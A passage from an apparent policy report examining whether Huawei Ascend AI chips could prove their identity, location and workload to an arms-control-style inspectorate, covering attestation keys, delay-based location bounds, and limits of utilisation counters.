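A chip can therefore conform without secure boot, a TEE or any cryptographic proof of its identity. The mandatory identifier can be a number that the chip returns in response to a command, and the tester may accept the manufacturer's documents instead. The recommended identity certificate would be much more useful to an inspectorate. To test it, the tester sends the device an identity request and verifies the chain of certificates it returns. Passing this test would be good evidence that an Ascend chip has a working way to prove its identity. No description of one has been found in Huawei's public manuals.

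The mandatory rule against older firmware would forbid the kind of rollback that Huawei explained to a customer in 2024. The tester builds firmware with a lower version number than the installed version and tries to load it. To pass, the chip must reject it. A product that still behaved as it did in 2024 might well fail this test, depending on whether the tester was allowed to change the setting first.

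Some of the recommended tests are demanding. For side-channel attacks, the tester takes at least 100,000 measurements of power use or electromagnetic emissions. For fault injection, the tester disturbs the chip at least 10,000 times during start-up to try to bypass secure boot. In both cases, the manufacturer must provide a precise timing signal, which makes the attack easier than it would be for an outsider. To test a TEE, the tester tries to read or alter its memory through the operating system, the hypervisor and physical probes. This is closer to what a dishonest owner could do than the HSM evaluation was, but the standard sets no minimum effort for the probing.

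No clause of the standard requires a chip to report its location or workload, or to sign a statement of which firmware it is running. The standard does not list any chips assessed against it, and no public result for an Ascend is known. If Huawei presented a certificate of conformity, an inspectorate would need the full test report to see whether the laboratory had run any of the recommended tests.

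## Could the features prove which chip is reporting?

Anyone who reads a card's serial number can copy it, so the number doesn't prove which card is reporting. To prove its identity, a chip has to do something no other device can, which in practice means signing a fresh nonce with a key that never leaves the chip. Ascend's software lets owners read several identifying numbers. There is less evidence that the chips can prove their identity, and nearly all of it concerns the newest card.

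### What Ascend's tools can read

Administrators usually query Ascend cards with npu-smi. Huawei's *Atlas 300I Inference Card User Guide (Model 3010)* says that `npu-smi info -l` lists the NPUs in a server, but that the product name and serial number are not always available. Huawei gives `npu-smi info -i <id> -t board` as the command for one device's basic hardware details. A user's blog post, *昇腾Ascend之npu-smi工具在Atlas 200I DK A2的简单使用*, shows that the output on a small developer kit includes the manufacturer, serial number and firmware version. The post also shows npu-smi printing a "die ID", a 160-bit number for the silicon itself.

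Huawei's *Querying Real-Time Device Status* describes another Huawei tool, ascend-dmi, which reports a card's serial number, chip ID and die ID. Some items appear only if the administrator logs in as root and runs the tool outside a container, according to Huawei's *Real-Time Device Status*.

Other programs can get the same kind of information through the DCMI programming interface. The functions for older chips appear in *List of all items*, the documentation for a Rust version of DCMI. Huawei renamed the functions for the Ascend 950, and *Interface List*, the DCMI reference for the Atlas 350 card, gives the new names. Both sets of functions can read the electronic label, which is product information stored on the card.

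| What it returns | Command or function |
|---|---|
| List of NPUs | `npu-smi info -l` |
| Serial number, manufacturer and firmware version | `npu-smi info -i <id> -t board` |
| Card serial number, chip ID and die ID | `ascend-dmi -i --dt` |
| Electronic label | `dcmi_get_device_elabel_info`, or `dcmiv2_get_device_elabel_info` on the Ascend 950 |
| Die ID | `dcmi_get_device_die_v2`, or `dcmiv2_get_device_die_id` on the Ascend 950 |

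None of these pages mentions a signature on any of the values. The function declarations for the Ascend 950 (Huawei, 2026) are a further reason to think the values are unsigned. A program requests the die ID by supplying only a device number and a die type, and the electronic label by supplying only a device number. Neither function accepts a nonce, so even a signed reply could be an old one.

Every value also passes through a driver and a library on the host, which the owner controls. The owner could alter the library to return the serial number of a card that is no longer there, or write a script that outputs serial numbers on a computer with no Ascend card. Passing the card through to a confidential virtual machine would remove the host's software from this path, but a counterfeit card could still return copied serial numbers.

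Unsigned numbers are still useful for bookkeeping. An inspector beside an open server can compare them with the printed label and shipping records, and two sites that report the same die ID would need to explain the duplicate. An agreement has to state whether it counts cards or chips, because some cards, including the Atlas 300I, hold several chips.

### A way to request signed evidence from the Atlas 350

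The Atlas 350 reference lists two further functions, `dcmiv2_get_attest_evidence` and `dcmiv2_get_attest_cert`. Judging by their names, they let a customer request attestation evidence from the card and the certificate of the key that signed it. Huawei's white paper describes a measurement report from the NPU but no way to request one, which these functions probably provide for the Ascend 950. The list for older chips contains no equivalent.

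openEuler hosts an attestation service, the Global Trust Authority, that can check such evidence. According to openEuler's *AGENTS.md*, a guide in the project's repository, the service accepts evidence from Ascend NPUs, TPMs, iTrustee and confidential virtual machines. An inspectorate could presumably run its own copy, and the source code should show what the NPU's evidence contains.

Huawei's file of declarations does not include either function, and the function names do not show whether the evidence includes a nonce, which key signs it, or whose root certificate the chain leads to. Someone with an Atlas 350 could find out most of this in an afternoon by requesting the certificate, checking who issued it, and requesting evidence twice to see what changes.

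### Which part does each key identify?

An attestation key identifies the component that holds it, and in an Ascend server that component is often not the Ascend chip.

| Candidate | Part it identifies | Endorser | Can an outsider get the certificates? | If the card moves to another server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE key on the NPU | The Ascend chip, if each chip has its own secret | Presumably Huawei | Possibly on the Atlas 350; no known way on older chips | The key moves with the card |
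| Kunpeng attestation key | The host processor | Huawei | Yes, for confidential virtual machines | The old server still answers with the same key |
| TPM key | The TPM on the server board | The TPM's manufacturer | Usually | The old server still answers with the same key |
| PMCC factors | The NPU that holds them | None documented | No certificates described | The factors presumably move with the card |

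The DICE key, which the chip derives from a built-in secret and its firmware, is the only one of the four that could serve as a proper identity for an Ascend. Huawei states in its white paper that the hardware root of trust in its storage servers makes a machine's identity unique and impossible to forge, but for the NPU it states only that the measurement report contains an "NPU identity". Identity checks are more explicit for other Chinese accelerators. For example, published code from the chipmaker Hygon uses an accelerator's chip ID to obtain the certificate for its key, and checks the nonce in the accelerator's report.

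The Kunpeng key is better documented, and an inspectorate could use it today to recognise a host, but it provides no evidence about the cards in that host. A server shipped with eight Ascend cards would give the same valid report after the owner removed all eight. *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026), a draft standard for devices attached to confidential virtual machines, requires the device itself to supply evidence of its identity, firmware and configuration.

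An advantage of a TPM key is that a company other than Huawei usually endorses it. But a registry of TPM keys would count TPMs rather than servers, because the TPM is often a small module that plugs into the board. An owner could move it to a different server, which would then take over the old server's identity.

On rented servers, even the TPM may not be a physical part. Huawei Cloud's *Cryptographic Attestation* describes the QingTian TPM as a virtual device. It also describes signed documents for QingTian Enclaves that can include a nonce and the ID of the rented virtual machine. These documents carry the root and intermediate certificates needed to check them, according to Huawei Cloud's *Document Signature Verification*. An outsider can verify which virtual machine answered, but the customer could delete that machine and create another on the same hardware.

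In principle, an inspectorate could use PMCC as a crude identity test by preparing a small secret model for one card and later checking that the card still gave the right answers. However, Huawei says that operators can register, rotate and revoke the obfuscation factors that tie the model to the card, and a registry could not rely on an identity that the owner can replace. Anyone who obtained the secret model could also give the right answers without the card.

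### A registry of 1,000 cards

To see what a good key would achieve, suppose that Ascend cards can sign a nonce and that an inspectorate has enrolled 1,000 single-chip cards in a registry, which holds each card's public key, die ID and serial number. The inspectorate sends each card a different nonce and allows an hour for replies. It receives 965 valid replies.

The inspectorate should count distinct keys rather than answers, because 15 cards have answered twice and the 965 answers therefore come from 950 cards. A repeated answer is usually harmless, since software often resends a message that isn't acknowledged. It is suspicious if the two answers list different firmware or arrive at the same moment through different servers, because the owner may be routing challenges from several servers to one card or may have copied its key. Anonymous attestation, which iTrustee offers, would have hidden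 the duplicates.

Fifty cards are silent. They may be broken, switched off, in transit, sold, or busy with work that the owner does not want to interrupt, and nothing in the missing replies distinguishes these cases. The inspectorate can at least ask whether fifty is a plausible number. If each card has a 1 percent chance of being out of service on a given day, independently of the others, the expected number is 10, with a standard deviation of

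√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1.

Fifty silent cards would be almost 13 standard deviations above the expected number if cards failed independently. They do not, because a power fault disables every card in a server, and seven failed servers with eight cards each would stop 56 cards from reporting. The inspectorate would therefore have good reason to ask for an explanation and to visit, but not yet to allege a violation.

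The owner's true total is

N = 950 + h + u,

where h is the number of silent cards the owner still has and u is the number of cards that nobody ever enrolled. The inspectorate knows that h is between 0 and 50, but the challenges give no information about u. The owner could have another 5,000 cards in the next building and the replies would be identical. The result is a minimum of 950 with no maximum, and even the minimum assumes that each key exists in exactly one chip.

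How much this matters depends on the agreement. A minimum count is enough if the owner has to show that it has not resold its cards. But if the agreement limits how many cards the owner may have, the inspectorate needs a maximum count, and the owner can evade the limit by leaving cards unenrolled.

Physical inspection can help with u. Say the site has 150 servers, 25 of which contain unenrolled cards, and the inspectors open 20 at random. The chance that they miss all 25 is

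(125/150) × (124/149) × … × (106/131) ≈ 0.02.

A day's work would therefore probably expose a violation of that size, but to find cards at a site they don't know about, the inspectors would have to rely on production records, electricity use, satellite images and informants.

### What depends on Huawei's honesty

If Huawei endorses the keys, the registry depends on Huawei to certify only keys that are inside real Ascend chips, give each chip its own key, and keep no copies of the secrets. To support a limit on the number of cards, Huawei must also enrol every chip it makes.

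Huawei could help a laboratory hide chips by issuing false certificates for 50 extra keys, which the laboratory would use on an ordinary computer. The laboratory could then send 50 real cards to a secret site while the registry continued to show 1,000 at the declared one. To help a laboratory exceed a limit, Huawei would instead ship cards without certificates. A public list of every certificate Huawei issued would help an inspectorate spot an implausibly large number, but it would not reveal chips that Huawei had left off the list.

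Businesses face a milder version of the problem. CNCF (2025), from a foundation for open-source cloud software, considers a large company that runs Intel or AMD servers and must share the root of trust with a third-party authority. It asks whether the root of trust can be partly separated from the vendor without weakening security. Such companies mostly want flexibility and independent checks, and few suspect that Intel is forging reports for a rival. A treaty inspectorate would have to consider that Huawei might do the equivalent.

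### Enrolling cards without Huawei's certificates

An inspectorate could issue its own certificates for keys that Huawei's chips already hold. A specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-centre hardware, lets a party issue device identity certificates that trace back to its own root key. With DICE, the inspectorate would have to certify each chip's long-lived identity key, because if it certified the short-lived keys, all 1,000 cards would fail their checks after a routine update.

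Manufacturers differ in how far they let customers load their own certificates. Nvidia's ConnectX-9 network card keeps the manufacturer's certificate chain in one slot and lets customers load their own chains into others, according to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. Nvidia's external root-of-trust chips accept only certificates that lead back to Nvidia (Nvidia, 2025).

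Some Ascend products appear to have a function of this kind, but it is meant for TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary network connections. An unofficial command list, *npu smi*, includes `npu-smi info -t tls-csr-get -i <id> -c <chip>`, which produces a certificate signing request (a standard message that asks an authority to certify a public key), and a matching command that loads the finished certificate. Nothing in the list ties the TLS key to the chip's root of trust or to its firmware measurements. One name in the Rust documentation also suggests that a command can create the key. If the owner could repeat that command, one card could enrol several times. Support also varies, and Huawei says a related setting does not work on the Atlas 200I A2.

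With a suitable key, inspectors could enrol a card as follows:

1. They remove the card from the owner's server and compare its label with the shipping records.
2. They put it into a test server of their own, which runs their own copy of the driver and has no network connection.
3. They send the card a nonce and check its signature.
4. They record the public key with the serial number and die ID, issue a certificate from the inspectorate's root, and put a tamper-evident seal on the card.

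Because the test server is offline, the answer must come from the card, unless there is a hidden radio. The registry would then contain only keys that inspectors had found in physical cards, so Huawei could not add keys that belong to no real card. Some chips, probably including those in SuperPoDs, do not come on removable cards, so inspectors would have to disconnect and test the whole server.

At ten minutes a card, enrolling 1,000 cards would take about 167 hours. Enrolling the roughly 1.1 million accelerators that Huawei now ships in a year would take about 183,000 hours, or a year's work for some 90 people. That is a lot of work, but it would cost little compared with the chips. Enrolling new chips at the factory as they receive their keys would be cheaper, and inspectors there could also count every finished chip, which would bring them closer to a maximum count.

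Independent enrolment does not rule out copied keys. If Huawei had kept a copy of a chip's secret, it could impersonate that chip, and the inspectorate's own certificate would make the response look genuine. Opening a few randomly chosen chips might show that they were real Ascends with the expected circuits, but not whether copies of their secrets existed elsewhere. This is another reason to have inspectors at the factory when the keys are installed.

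## Could they show where a chip is?

No Ascend, Atlas or Kunpeng product is known to have a function that establishes its location. The tokens from Kunpeng's confidential virtual machines contain no location field, and the serial numbers and die IDs of Ascend cards don't change when the cards are moved. The lack of a known function is only weak evidence that none exists, because Huawei's full manuals for the iBMC and for cluster management might describe one.

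Those manuals probably describe location fields that an administrator fills in by hand. SNMP, a standard protocol for managing network equipment, has one called sysLocation, which typically holds a building, room or rack number. If the owner moves the server to another city, the field stays the same until somebody edits it. It helps a technician find a broken server, but it is useless for verifying location because the owner can enter a false one.

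Satellite positioning is not a good substitute. GPS signals often can't get through data centre walls, and an attacker can fake them, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. Most proposals for locating AI chips instead use the time a signed reply takes to arrive. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early comparison of the options, judged this approach the most promising.

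### Turning time into distance

The method needs a landmark, which is a trusted server at a known location. The landmark sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock. The chip signs the nonce with its attestation key and sends the signature back, and the landmark stops the clock when the signature arrives. The signal has to travel there and back, so the chip's distance d from the landmark satisfies

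d ≤ v·t/2,

where t is the round-trip time and v is the highest speed at which the signal could have travelled. Light covers about 300,000 kilometres per second in a vacuum and about 200,000 in ordinary optical fibre. A reply after 1 millisecond therefore puts the chip within 150 km at the first speed, or about 100 km at the second.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) uses the speed of light in fibre, which is reasonable for checking a commercial cloud provider. An inspectorate should use the speed of light in a vacuum, because a well-funded owner could install radio links or hollow-core fibre, which carry signals at close to that speed.

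A reply cannot travel faster than light, so a quick one shows that the chip is near the landmark. A slow reply shows very little, because the chip may be far away or the owner may have delayed the reply. The inspectorate can therefore rule out a forbidden site only by confirming that the chip is somewhere else.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) warns that owners can also shorten reply times by using private fibre and faster connections. This would make a chip seem closer than it is to a landmark that assumed the slow, indirect routes of the ordinary internet, but it would not defeat a bound based on the speed of light in a vacuum.

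With several landmarks, the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. A dishonest or mistaken landmark that reports too short a time can exclude the chip's true position. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) proposes signed delay measurements and a way of combining them that tolerates a large fraction of dishonest participants, which would matter if rival governments each ran some of the landmarks.

### How signing time widens the bound

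The clock also runs while the chip is signing. If the signal needs 1 millisecond to travel and the chip needs 5 milliseconds to sign, the landmark measures 6 milliseconds and the bound grows sixfold. A separate security chip such as a TPM can easily take 100 milliseconds, which makes the bound almost useless:

| Travel time | Signing time | Bound at vacuum speed | Bound at fibre speed |
|---|---|---|---|
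| 1 ms | 0 ms | 150 km | 100 km |
| 1 ms | 5 ms | 900 km | 600 km |
| 1 ms | 100 ms | 15,150 km | 10,100 km |

If the inspectorate knows the shortest possible signing time, s, it can subtract it:

d ≤ v(t − s)/2.

But s has to be the shortest signing time the owner could achieve, which may be less than the normal time. If the inspectorate subtracts 5 milliseconds and the owner overclocks the chip to sign in 4, the extra millisecond lets the owner move the chip up to 150 km beyond the calculated bound. Subtracting too little makes the bound looser, but it remains true.

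Network equipment adds further delay. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) cites earlier measurements of about 5 milliseconds of extra delay at the edge of the network, as much as signing adds in the example. Using a landmark in the same building avoids most of this delay. Signing time is then the main source of error, and the inspectorate would want to remove it altogether.

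Distance-bounding protocols do this by moving the signature out of the timed exchange. In one version, the chip and the landmark first agree on two secret strings of random bits. The landmark then sends a random 0 or 1, and the chip immediately returns the next bit from the first string for a 0 or from the second for a 1. They repeat this many times, and the signature authenticates the session separately. An owner who has moved the chip could send it guessed challenges in advance, but would still give the right answer in only about three rounds out of four. The chance of passing 64 rounds is

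(3/4)⁶⁴ ≈ 0.00000001,

or one in 100 million. An Ascend chip would need new firmware to take part in such an exchange.

### What a reply from an Ascend server would locate

The calculation gives the location of the key that signed the nonce, so an inspectorate has to know which part of the server holds that key.

| Key | What a timely reply would locate | Can an outsider have it sign a nonce? |
|---|---|---|
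| NPU attestation key | The Ascend chip | Possibly on the Atlas 350; no known way on older chips |
| Key for confidential virtual machine tokens | The host processor | Yes, through the challenge field |
| iTrustee attestation key | The host processor | Yes, if the server has the TrustZone Kit |
| TPM key | The TPM on the server board | Yes |
| DICE key of the management controller | The controller on the server board | No known way |

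There is no known published signing time for any of these keys. Someone with the hardware could measure it by sending a few thousand nonces and recording the fastest reply, but this would not show how fast a modified machine could reply.

Only the first key would locate an Ascend chip. If the owner shipped a server's removable cards to another province, the Kunpeng processor and the TPM would still reply from the old site just as quickly. The host's location is better evidence of where the NPUs are if they are fixed to the same board as the processor and inspectors have sealed the case.

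With suitable firmware, the always-on management controller could confirm the location of a server whose NPUs were switched off. But Avellar and Grunewald note that chips cannot respond to a landmark while they are being shipped or stored in a warehouse.

An inspectorate might be able to run a rough location check on the Atlas 350 without new firmware, but only if `dcmiv2_get_attest_evidence` accepts a nonce. Huawei's list of functions does not show whether it does. If so, a small program on the host could receive the nonce, call the function and return the result. The program and the driver would not have to be trustworthy, because tampering with them could only delay or spoil the reply. An owner who relayed the nonce to a card in another city would lengthen the round-trip time.

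The method also depends on the key existing in only one place. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that an adversary with physical access might extract a key with tools such as a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope. The owner could then leave an ordinary computer at the declared site to answer with the stolen key while using the chip elsewhere. A copy of the key kept by Huawei would make the same deception possible.

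### What the tests have shown

As far as is known, other developers have tested location checks only on Nvidia's chips. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version works on the H100. They estimate that developing the firmware would cost less than $1 million and that a network of landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They say the method could be ready in about a year, whereas *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated two to four years and expected fairly low precision.

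Alpay and Alpay used public measurement servers to check where rented GPUs were. For a B200, they collected round-trip times from 169 servers around the world and discarded one because its time was impossibly short for the server's registered location. The other 168 times placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations tested. The round trip to the nearest server took 0.79 milliseconds, which puts the machine within 79 km of that server if signals travel at fibre speed, or within about 118 km under the safer assumption that they travel at the speed of light in a vacuum.

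Precision was lower where fewer landmarks were nearby. The researchers placed an older V100 within 270 km of its declared site. For another machine, said to be in Sofia, they timed signals to 30 landmarks, and the tightest bound was 3,168 km, which ruled out Tokyo and New York but not Reykjavik.

In the B200 test, the timed replies came from a network port on the host, not the GPU. The researchers separately measured timing differences inside the GPU and used them as a fingerprint to identify it. They argue that the fingerprint closes the loophole that would let a host forward challenges to another machine. But the network reply did not contain the fingerprint, so the test located the host without showing whether the GPU was attached to it.

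Tee and Happel would put the fingerprint into the timed reply. Each challenge would start a small program whose result depended on tiny manufacturing differences in the chip, so there would be no key to steal. In tests on 24 H200s, they matched 98.8 percent of single results to the right chip, and all of them when they took the better of two runs, but each run took about 2.9 seconds. If an owner could shorten that by 1 percent, they would save 29 milliseconds, enough for the chip to be more than 4,000 km farther away than it appeared. The method therefore looks more promising for identifying chips than for locating them, at least until someone makes the program much faster and its running time very predictable.

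An inspectorate could also check locations without using any feature of the chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest choosing serial numbers at random and giving owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or trade office. For removable Ascend cards, this would require the owner's cooperation but not Huawei's. Two days is enough to fly a card across China, so the check would show roughly which country the cards were in but give little information about the city. Inspectors would also have to make sure the owner had not put the requested serial number on a different card.

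### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia is the furthest along in deploying location checks. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that data-centre operators install to monitor their GPUs. The location feature uses the chips' confidential-computing functions and communication delays to Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia planned to support its Blackwell chips first and was considering older ones. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Nvidia has confirmed the software can show which country a chip is in.

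Owners can avoid an optional tool by not installing it, and Nvidia's new requirement for some overseas cloud providers only partly solves this problem. The tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs when Nvidia announced the requirement in November 2026, according to CBS News. That is less than a sixth of the accelerators that IDC estimates Nvidia shipped to China alone in the first half of the year. Nvidia will also check some sites in person, but it has not disclosed any penalties for non-compliance, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

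The Chip Security Act would give location checks a legal basis for exported American chips. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), members of Congress introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026. The approval came a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. The bill does not prescribe one method. A July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), listed on-site audits, periodic certifications and timed replies to a trusted landmark.

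By November 2026, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Act, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Congress was still negotiating the final text at the start of December. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

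The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could comply. Nvidia has not confirmed his account, though its own software makes it hard to argue that a rough location check is infeasible. Security is a more serious objection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that compulsory location features could weaken the systems that use the chips. The risk depends on the design, since a function that only signs a nonce gives an attacker much less to exploit than an agent that can read the machine's state or receive commands.

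### The H20 dispute and Chinese consent

Chinese authorities have already objected to location functions in American chips. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and backdoor risks in the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. Earlier that month, the White House called for the government to explore using location features to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern", as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports.

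Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Its security chief, David Reber, wrote that there was no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the confidential computing capabilities*. When Nvidia launched its monitoring software a few months later, it repeated that its GPUs had no tracking hardware and no kill switches, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*. There is no known public technical evidence that the H20 contained a hidden tracking function. But Nvidia's denial could not fully rule out tracking, because a location check based on delay needs only a key, a network connection and some software, all of which ordinary servers have.

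Beijing also has some reason to suspect that location checks could lead to remote control. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy suggested that regulators might remotely lock or slow chips in restricted places if chips later gained suitable mechanisms. The Chip Security Act would not allow this. But Foster plans to propose a law requiring advanced chips to verify their licences before they could operate.

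In the dispute, the authorities objected to functions that a foreign company might control and Chinese customers might not be able to see, so it is not good evidence that Beijing would reject a location function in Ascend chips. If Huawei wrote the firmware and Chinese engineers could inspect it, that objection would mostly disappear, and the government might even welcome a way to find out where scarce domestic chips had gone. It would probably be much less willing to share that information with a foreign inspectorate. The locations of China's AI data centres would be useful to foreign intelligence services and, in a war, to anyone choosing targets.

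### A reciprocal scheme

Beijing would have more reason to agree if American chips reported to a Chinese or joint inspectorate on the same terms. The New START arms control treaty is a precedent for both sides giving up some secrecy in exchange for the same information about each other. Under it, the United States and Russia gave each long-range missile a unique identifier and notified each other when missiles moved between declared sites.

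A chip could also report that it is in an allowed area without revealing its exact location. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a chip that contacts landmarks itself, possibly without identifying itself to them, and then signs only a statement that it is in an allowable area. *V-GAP* (2026), an early IETF draft for internet standards, would use a zero-knowledge proof to convince the verifier that a device is inside an approved zone without revealing its coordinates. In both cases, somebody has to decide which areas are allowed, and the verifier has to trust the chip's firmware, which on Ascend needs Huawei's signature, to calculate the answer correctly.

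A simpler scheme could start with data centres that both governments already know about. Each side would put sealed landmarks in the other's declared buildings, and inspectors would confirm the landmarks' positions during visits. The landmarks could time replies over the building's local network, so the site wouldn't need an internet connection. They would need to report only whether each enrolled chip had replied quickly enough to be on the site. This would reveal no new locations, and would locate chips far more precisely than landmarks outside China's borders could.

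The owner might still try to move a landmark along with the chips, or break into it and copy its key. The inspectorate would need tamper-evident seals and perhaps a second landmark nearby to check the position of the first. It would also have to decide how long a chip could go without responding before that counted as a breach. If owners were allowed a week for repairs, they could use an enrolled chip elsewhere for six days and bring it back in time to respond.

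## Could they report what a chip is computing?

An enrolled card at a declared site would have the same key and location whether it was answering a chatbot's users or training a new model, so an inspectorate needs evidence about the work itself to tell which it is doing. Kunpeng hosts can sign evidence about the programs they start. Ascend's tools display how busy each NPU is, but no known Huawei feature signs those readings.

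### From approved firmware to approved work

A report on a chip's work could support four claims. The weakest is that approved firmware is running. It is harder to show that someone loaded an approved program, harder still to show how much computation the chip did, and hardest to show what kind of computation it was, such as training a large model.

| Claim | Documented evidence | Signed? | Could the owner alter it? |
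|---|---|---|---|
| Approved firmware is running | Boot measurements on the host; the measurement report that Huawei describes for the NPU | Yes on the host; presumably on the NPU | Not through software alone, unless the measuring code has a flaw |
| Someone loaded an approved program | Measurements of trusted applications, cVMs and containers | Yes, for programs on the host | Not the initial measurement; later ones depend on the guest's software |
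| The chip did a certain amount of computation | Utilisation, clock and power readings | No | Yes |
| The computation was of a certain kind | No direct evidence; only patterns in the readings | No | Yes |

A cVM's initial measurement may not identify a program that the guest fetches later. Huawei's confidential containers partly solve this. According to Huawei, a container collects the hash of its image, its settings and its security policy when it starts, and combines them with the evidence from virtCCA's monitor. A verifier can then identify the image, as long as the guest's software reports the hash correctly.

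Confirming that a server runs the expected container image does not establish its workload, because a container with PyTorch can train a model or run one, depending on a script that arrives after start-up. According to Huanqiu's *华为云基于CloudMatrix384的昇腾AI云服务全面上线* (2025), Huawei Cloud promotes its 384-NPU supernodes as able to run inference by day and training by night. An inspectorate that checked only the firmware and a general-purpose container could receive the same evidence for both workloads. On the NPU itself, application measurement probably covers Huawei's own system software and would not identify the customer's model.

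Huawei's white paper also mentions "hardware-based computing threat awareness", which detects cryptocurrency mining and ransomware. Detecting mining means telling one kind of computation from another, which is close to what an inspectorate needs. But Huawei's overview does not explain how the detection works. The feature is also meant to warn owners about intruders, so the owner would presumably control the alerts.

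### What Ascend's counters record

On a server with 910B chips, `npu-smi info` prints each chip's power, temperature, memory use and AI Core usage percentage, as a developer's notes titled *Basics* show. The AI Cores do the neural-network calculations, so their usage is the closest available measure of work. The tool can also query usage, memory and power separately, according to a Huawei manual for edge devices.

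For continuous monitoring, operators can install NPU Exporter, part of Huawei's MindCluster software. Its readings go into Prometheus, a database for measurements over time. Grafana's *ascend-npu-dashboard*, a display built for this data, includes these readings:

| Reading | What it could suggest about the work |
|---|---|
| AI Core utilisation and clock frequency | How much computation the chip is doing |
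| Power and temperature | Whether the chip is as busy as its utilisation figure implies |
| Memory in use, including by each process | How large the model is, and whether several programs share the chip |
| Network send and receive rates | Whether the chip is exchanging data with others, as in a large training run |

The network readings are available only on Atlas training products. The power figure covers only the processor on the 910 and 310 but the whole board on the 310P, so an inspectorate could not compare these figures directly. Huawei's *Atlas Center Training Server 23.0.3 (and Later) npu-smi Command Reference* (2024) refers to a "computing power allocation scenario", apparently a mode that divides one chip among several users, so the inspectorate would also need to know whether a utilisation figure covers a whole chip.

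Like the cards' serial numbers, these readings pass through host software that the owner can alter, and the owner could also edit the Prometheus database. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) points out that the owner could also record the counters during permitted work and replay them while a hidden job runs. Better analysis would not detect a careful replay, because the data would be genuine readings from earlier work.

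A cloud tenant has fewer opportunities to cheat than an owner. Huawei says that its cloud hypervisor regularly uploads its logs and monitoring data so that nobody can alter them locally. Huawei does not say whether these include NPU counters. Bare-metal servers do not run the hypervisor, so their tenants control the Ascend driver much as an owner would.

### Counting a month of operations

Suppose that an inspectorate wants to know how many arithmetic operations 1,000 Ascend cards performed in 30 days. If N is the number of cards, P the peak rate of each, u the average share of that rate that they achieve and t the time in seconds, the total is

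C = N × P × u × t.

Take a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, a round number assumed for this example, and an average utilisation of 40 percent. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so

C = 1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁴.

Every factor except the time can be wrong:

| Situation | True total | Total from the reports |
|---|---|---|
| All cards report correctly | 1.04 × 10²⁴ | 1.04 × 10²⁴ |
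| Another 500 cards do the same work but never report | 1.56 × 10²⁴ | 1.04 × 10²⁴ |
| The owner changes every reading from 40% to 20% | 1.04 × 10²⁴ | 0.52 × 10²⁴ |
| The counter shows that the cores were busy 80% of the time, but they reached only 40% of their peak rate | 1.04 × 10²⁴ | 2.07 × 10²⁴ |

The last case can arise without dishonesty. On many accelerators, "utilisation" means the share of time the cores were active, and a core waiting for data may still count as active. If AI Core utilisation works this way, it overstates the number of operations, and an inspectorate would need a counter that records arithmetic operations directly.

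The peak rate depends on the clock frequency and the number format, since chips usually perform more operations per second on shorter numbers. The inspectorate could measure it with the computing test in ascend-dmi, but the test does not show what the card did in the past. Huawei Cloud (2025) tells users to make sure that no service is running before they start such a test.

The inspectorate also cannot safely assume a typical utilisation rate. According to Huanqiu, Huawei Cloud says its supernodes raise the effective use of computing power by more than 50 percent. An increase in utilisation from 40 to 60 percent, for example, would raise the total computation performed by half without adding any cards.

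These errors matter more the closer the total is to a limit. An American executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). The 1,000 cards in the example reach about 1 percent of that threshold in a month, so they would be well below it even if the total were wrong by a factor of ten.

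A correct total of operations would still not show what the cards were used for. Running a language model takes about two operations per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change the weights and takes about four more, for a total of about six. With 1.04 × 10²⁴ operations, a laboratory could train a model with 70 billion weights on about 2.5 trillion tokens, or use the finished model to process about 7.4 trillion tokens. These uses would have very different consequences under an agreement that limited training.

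### Telling training from inference

Training and inference leave different patterns in a chip's power and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari tested whether ordinary counters are enough to tell the two apart. They read nine counters, including utilisation, memory, power, temperature and clock speed, once per second on nine Nvidia GPU models. They collected 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then learned to separate training from everything else.

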